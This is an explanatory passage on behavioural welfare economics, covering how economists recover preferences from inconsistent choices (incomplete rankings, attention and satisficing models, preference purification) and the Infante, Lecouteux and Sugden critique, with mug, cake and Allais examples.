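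In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious approach. As Infante and colleagues explain, Bernheim and Rangel separate the objects an agent chooses between from the conditions in which she chooses, such as how a shop displays its goods. They keep a comparison between objects only if changing the conditions doesn't reverse it.

Suppose one person values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. She always prefers the mug to $2, and always prefers $10 to the mug. The mug has no ranking against $4 or $5, because those comparisons depend on whether she already owns it. This doesn't mean she is indifferent, since she always prefers $5 to $4 and so can't be indifferent between the mug and each amount.

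We can describe this incomplete ranking with two utility functions, one valuing the mug at $3.12 and the other at $7.12. One option is better than another only if both functions rank it higher. This is less than a global utility function, but it is enough to advise her against paying $10 for a mug.

But caution doesn't always prevent mistakes. Suppose we apply the same rule to the guest, counting the other slices on the plate as part of the conditions. With four slices, her choice between any two of the three smaller ones reverses when a larger slice appears, so the rule discards those comparisons. She never takes the largest slice when she has an alternative, so the remaining comparisons put it below all the others. We would conclude that she likes it least, although she might be delighted if the host served it to her.

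Bernheim and Rangel suggest filling some of the gaps by discarding choices made when something impaired the agent's attention, reasoning or self-control. It isn't always clear which choices those are. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose snacks to eat a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. We might discard the afternoon choices because hunger distorts judgement. But if the snack will arrive in the late afternoon, we might instead discard the after-lunch choices, because people who have just eaten may forget what hunger feels like.

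### Modelling the distortion

If we know how a choice went wrong, we may be able to recover the preference behind it. In 2012 Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay did this for agents who don't notice every option. They assumed that removing an option the agent hasn't noticed doesn't change which options she notices.

Suppose Maria, whose choices between pairs of plans form a cycle, takes a when all three plans are available. She takes c when only a and c are available, so removing b changed her choice even though she hadn't chosen b. She must therefore have noticed b, and since she took a instead, she prefers a to b. We can learn this about her preferences even though no single ranking fits her choices, but we can't tell whether c comes first, last or in between.

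Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, relates a similar idea to the usual axioms. Weakening one of the consistency conditions between menus is equivalent to assuming that the agent perceives her own preferences imperfectly.

Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant, also in 2012, looked for an underlying preference that a specified distortion could turn into each of the rankings an agent shows in different circumstances. They applied this to small errors of assessment and to *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that is good enough. To illustrate the idea, suppose Maria ranks her plans b, a, c on one day and a, c, b on another, and that an error can swap only one pair of neighbouring plans. The only ranking within one swap of both is a, b, c, so this would be her true ranking, although she never stated it.

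The answer depends on the model being right. The guest switches from the medium slice to the small one when the large slice is removed. If we applied the attention model to her, we would conclude that she noticed the large slice and liked it less than the medium one, which is false if she was only being polite.

In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker considered a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They proposed fitting a form of prospect theory to the answers, then removing its extra weight on losses and its distortion of probabilities. Losing the mug weighs about 2.3 times as much as gaining it ($7.12 divided by $3.12), and removing this effect leaves a value of $3.12. But if the sellers had become attached to their mugs, $7.12 could be the right value for them. As with the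 planners and rewards in inverse reinforcement learning, we can't tell from the choices alone which part is the error.

### Is there a preference to recover?

Correcting for distortions makes most sense if a stable preference lies behind an agent's changing choices. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, for instance, describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term *preference purification* for the attempt to reconstruct such a stable preference.

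This is uncontroversial in some cases. If two companies sell identical electricity and a confusing tariff leads Maria to pick the more expensive one, she has made a mistake, because nobody wants to pay more for the same thing. Infante and colleagues accept this example but object to extending it to choices like the mug, where there is no objective ranking to determine which answer is correct.

They argue that purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, who has complete and stable preferences but is trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. To test this idea, they imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control, and ask whether the display would still affect his choice.

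SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not determine how to weigh health against pleasure. If it doesn't, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination, which still depends on the display. We could insist that a rational agent must have a complete ranking, but he might then have to invent part of it, and we would have little reason to say that Joe already had the invented preferences.

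The argument shows only that removing errors might leave context effects in place. It is hardest to answer when the agent has to trade off very different things, as Maria does with money and free time. Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful.

Psychologists who study *constructed preferences*, such as Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, argue that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it, and that the answer depends on the question. In their experiments, people often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet set a higher price on the second. On this view, asking for a price or offering a choice may help create the preference that the observer is trying to measure.

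Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied to Hausman's comment on the critique in *On the Econ within*. They clarified their account of behavioural welfare economics and acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. His own account is also compatible with their argument, because he thinks sound reasoning requires preferences to be transitive but doesn't require them to be complete.

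*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purifying preferences without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be defined as the ones that would make her attitudes coherent, whether or not any process in her mind would produce them.

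This answers the charge that purification relies on implausible psychology, but there may be several ways to make someone coherent, as Allais's gambles illustrate. In the first problem, people choose between 500,000 dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 2,500,000 dollars, an 89 per cent chance of 500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11 per cent chance of 500,000 dollars and a 10 per cent chance of 2,500,000. Many people take the certain money in the first problem and the chance of the larger prize in the second, which violates expected utility theory. They could become consistent by switching to the gamble in the first problem or to the smaller prize in the second, and the theory doesn't determine which change is better.

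*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the dispute as a conflict between axioms. One is that what is good for an agent doesn't depend on irrelevant context. Another, *consumer sovereignty*, is that we should defer to the consumer's own choices. The two are compatible if her choices don't depend on context either. But if she takes 5 dollars over a mug in one frame and keeps the mug in the other, respecting both choices makes her welfare depend on the frame, and keeping her welfare the same in both frames means overruling one of her choices.

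An experiment with mugs could provide evidence for either side. We could ask some people to sell a mug and others to choose between a mug and money, and then let everyone consider both versions for as long as they liked. We would have to hide the shop price, which might pull the answers towards the same number. We also couldn't tell people which answers were consistent, since they might change theirs just to be consistent. Savage admitted that his original answers to Allais still appealed to him after he had revised them.

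If both groups settled on about 5 dollars, and this value predicted their bids in a later auction, that would be evidence of a stable preference behind the original answers. If the sellers settled on 6 dollars and the choosers on 4, even though everyone understood both versions and nobody was tired, that would support Infante and colleagues. If the answers also shifted each time we asked in a new way, that would favour constructed preferences. We might still be able to fit a utility function to each person's final answers, but its values would depend partly on the questions we had asked.
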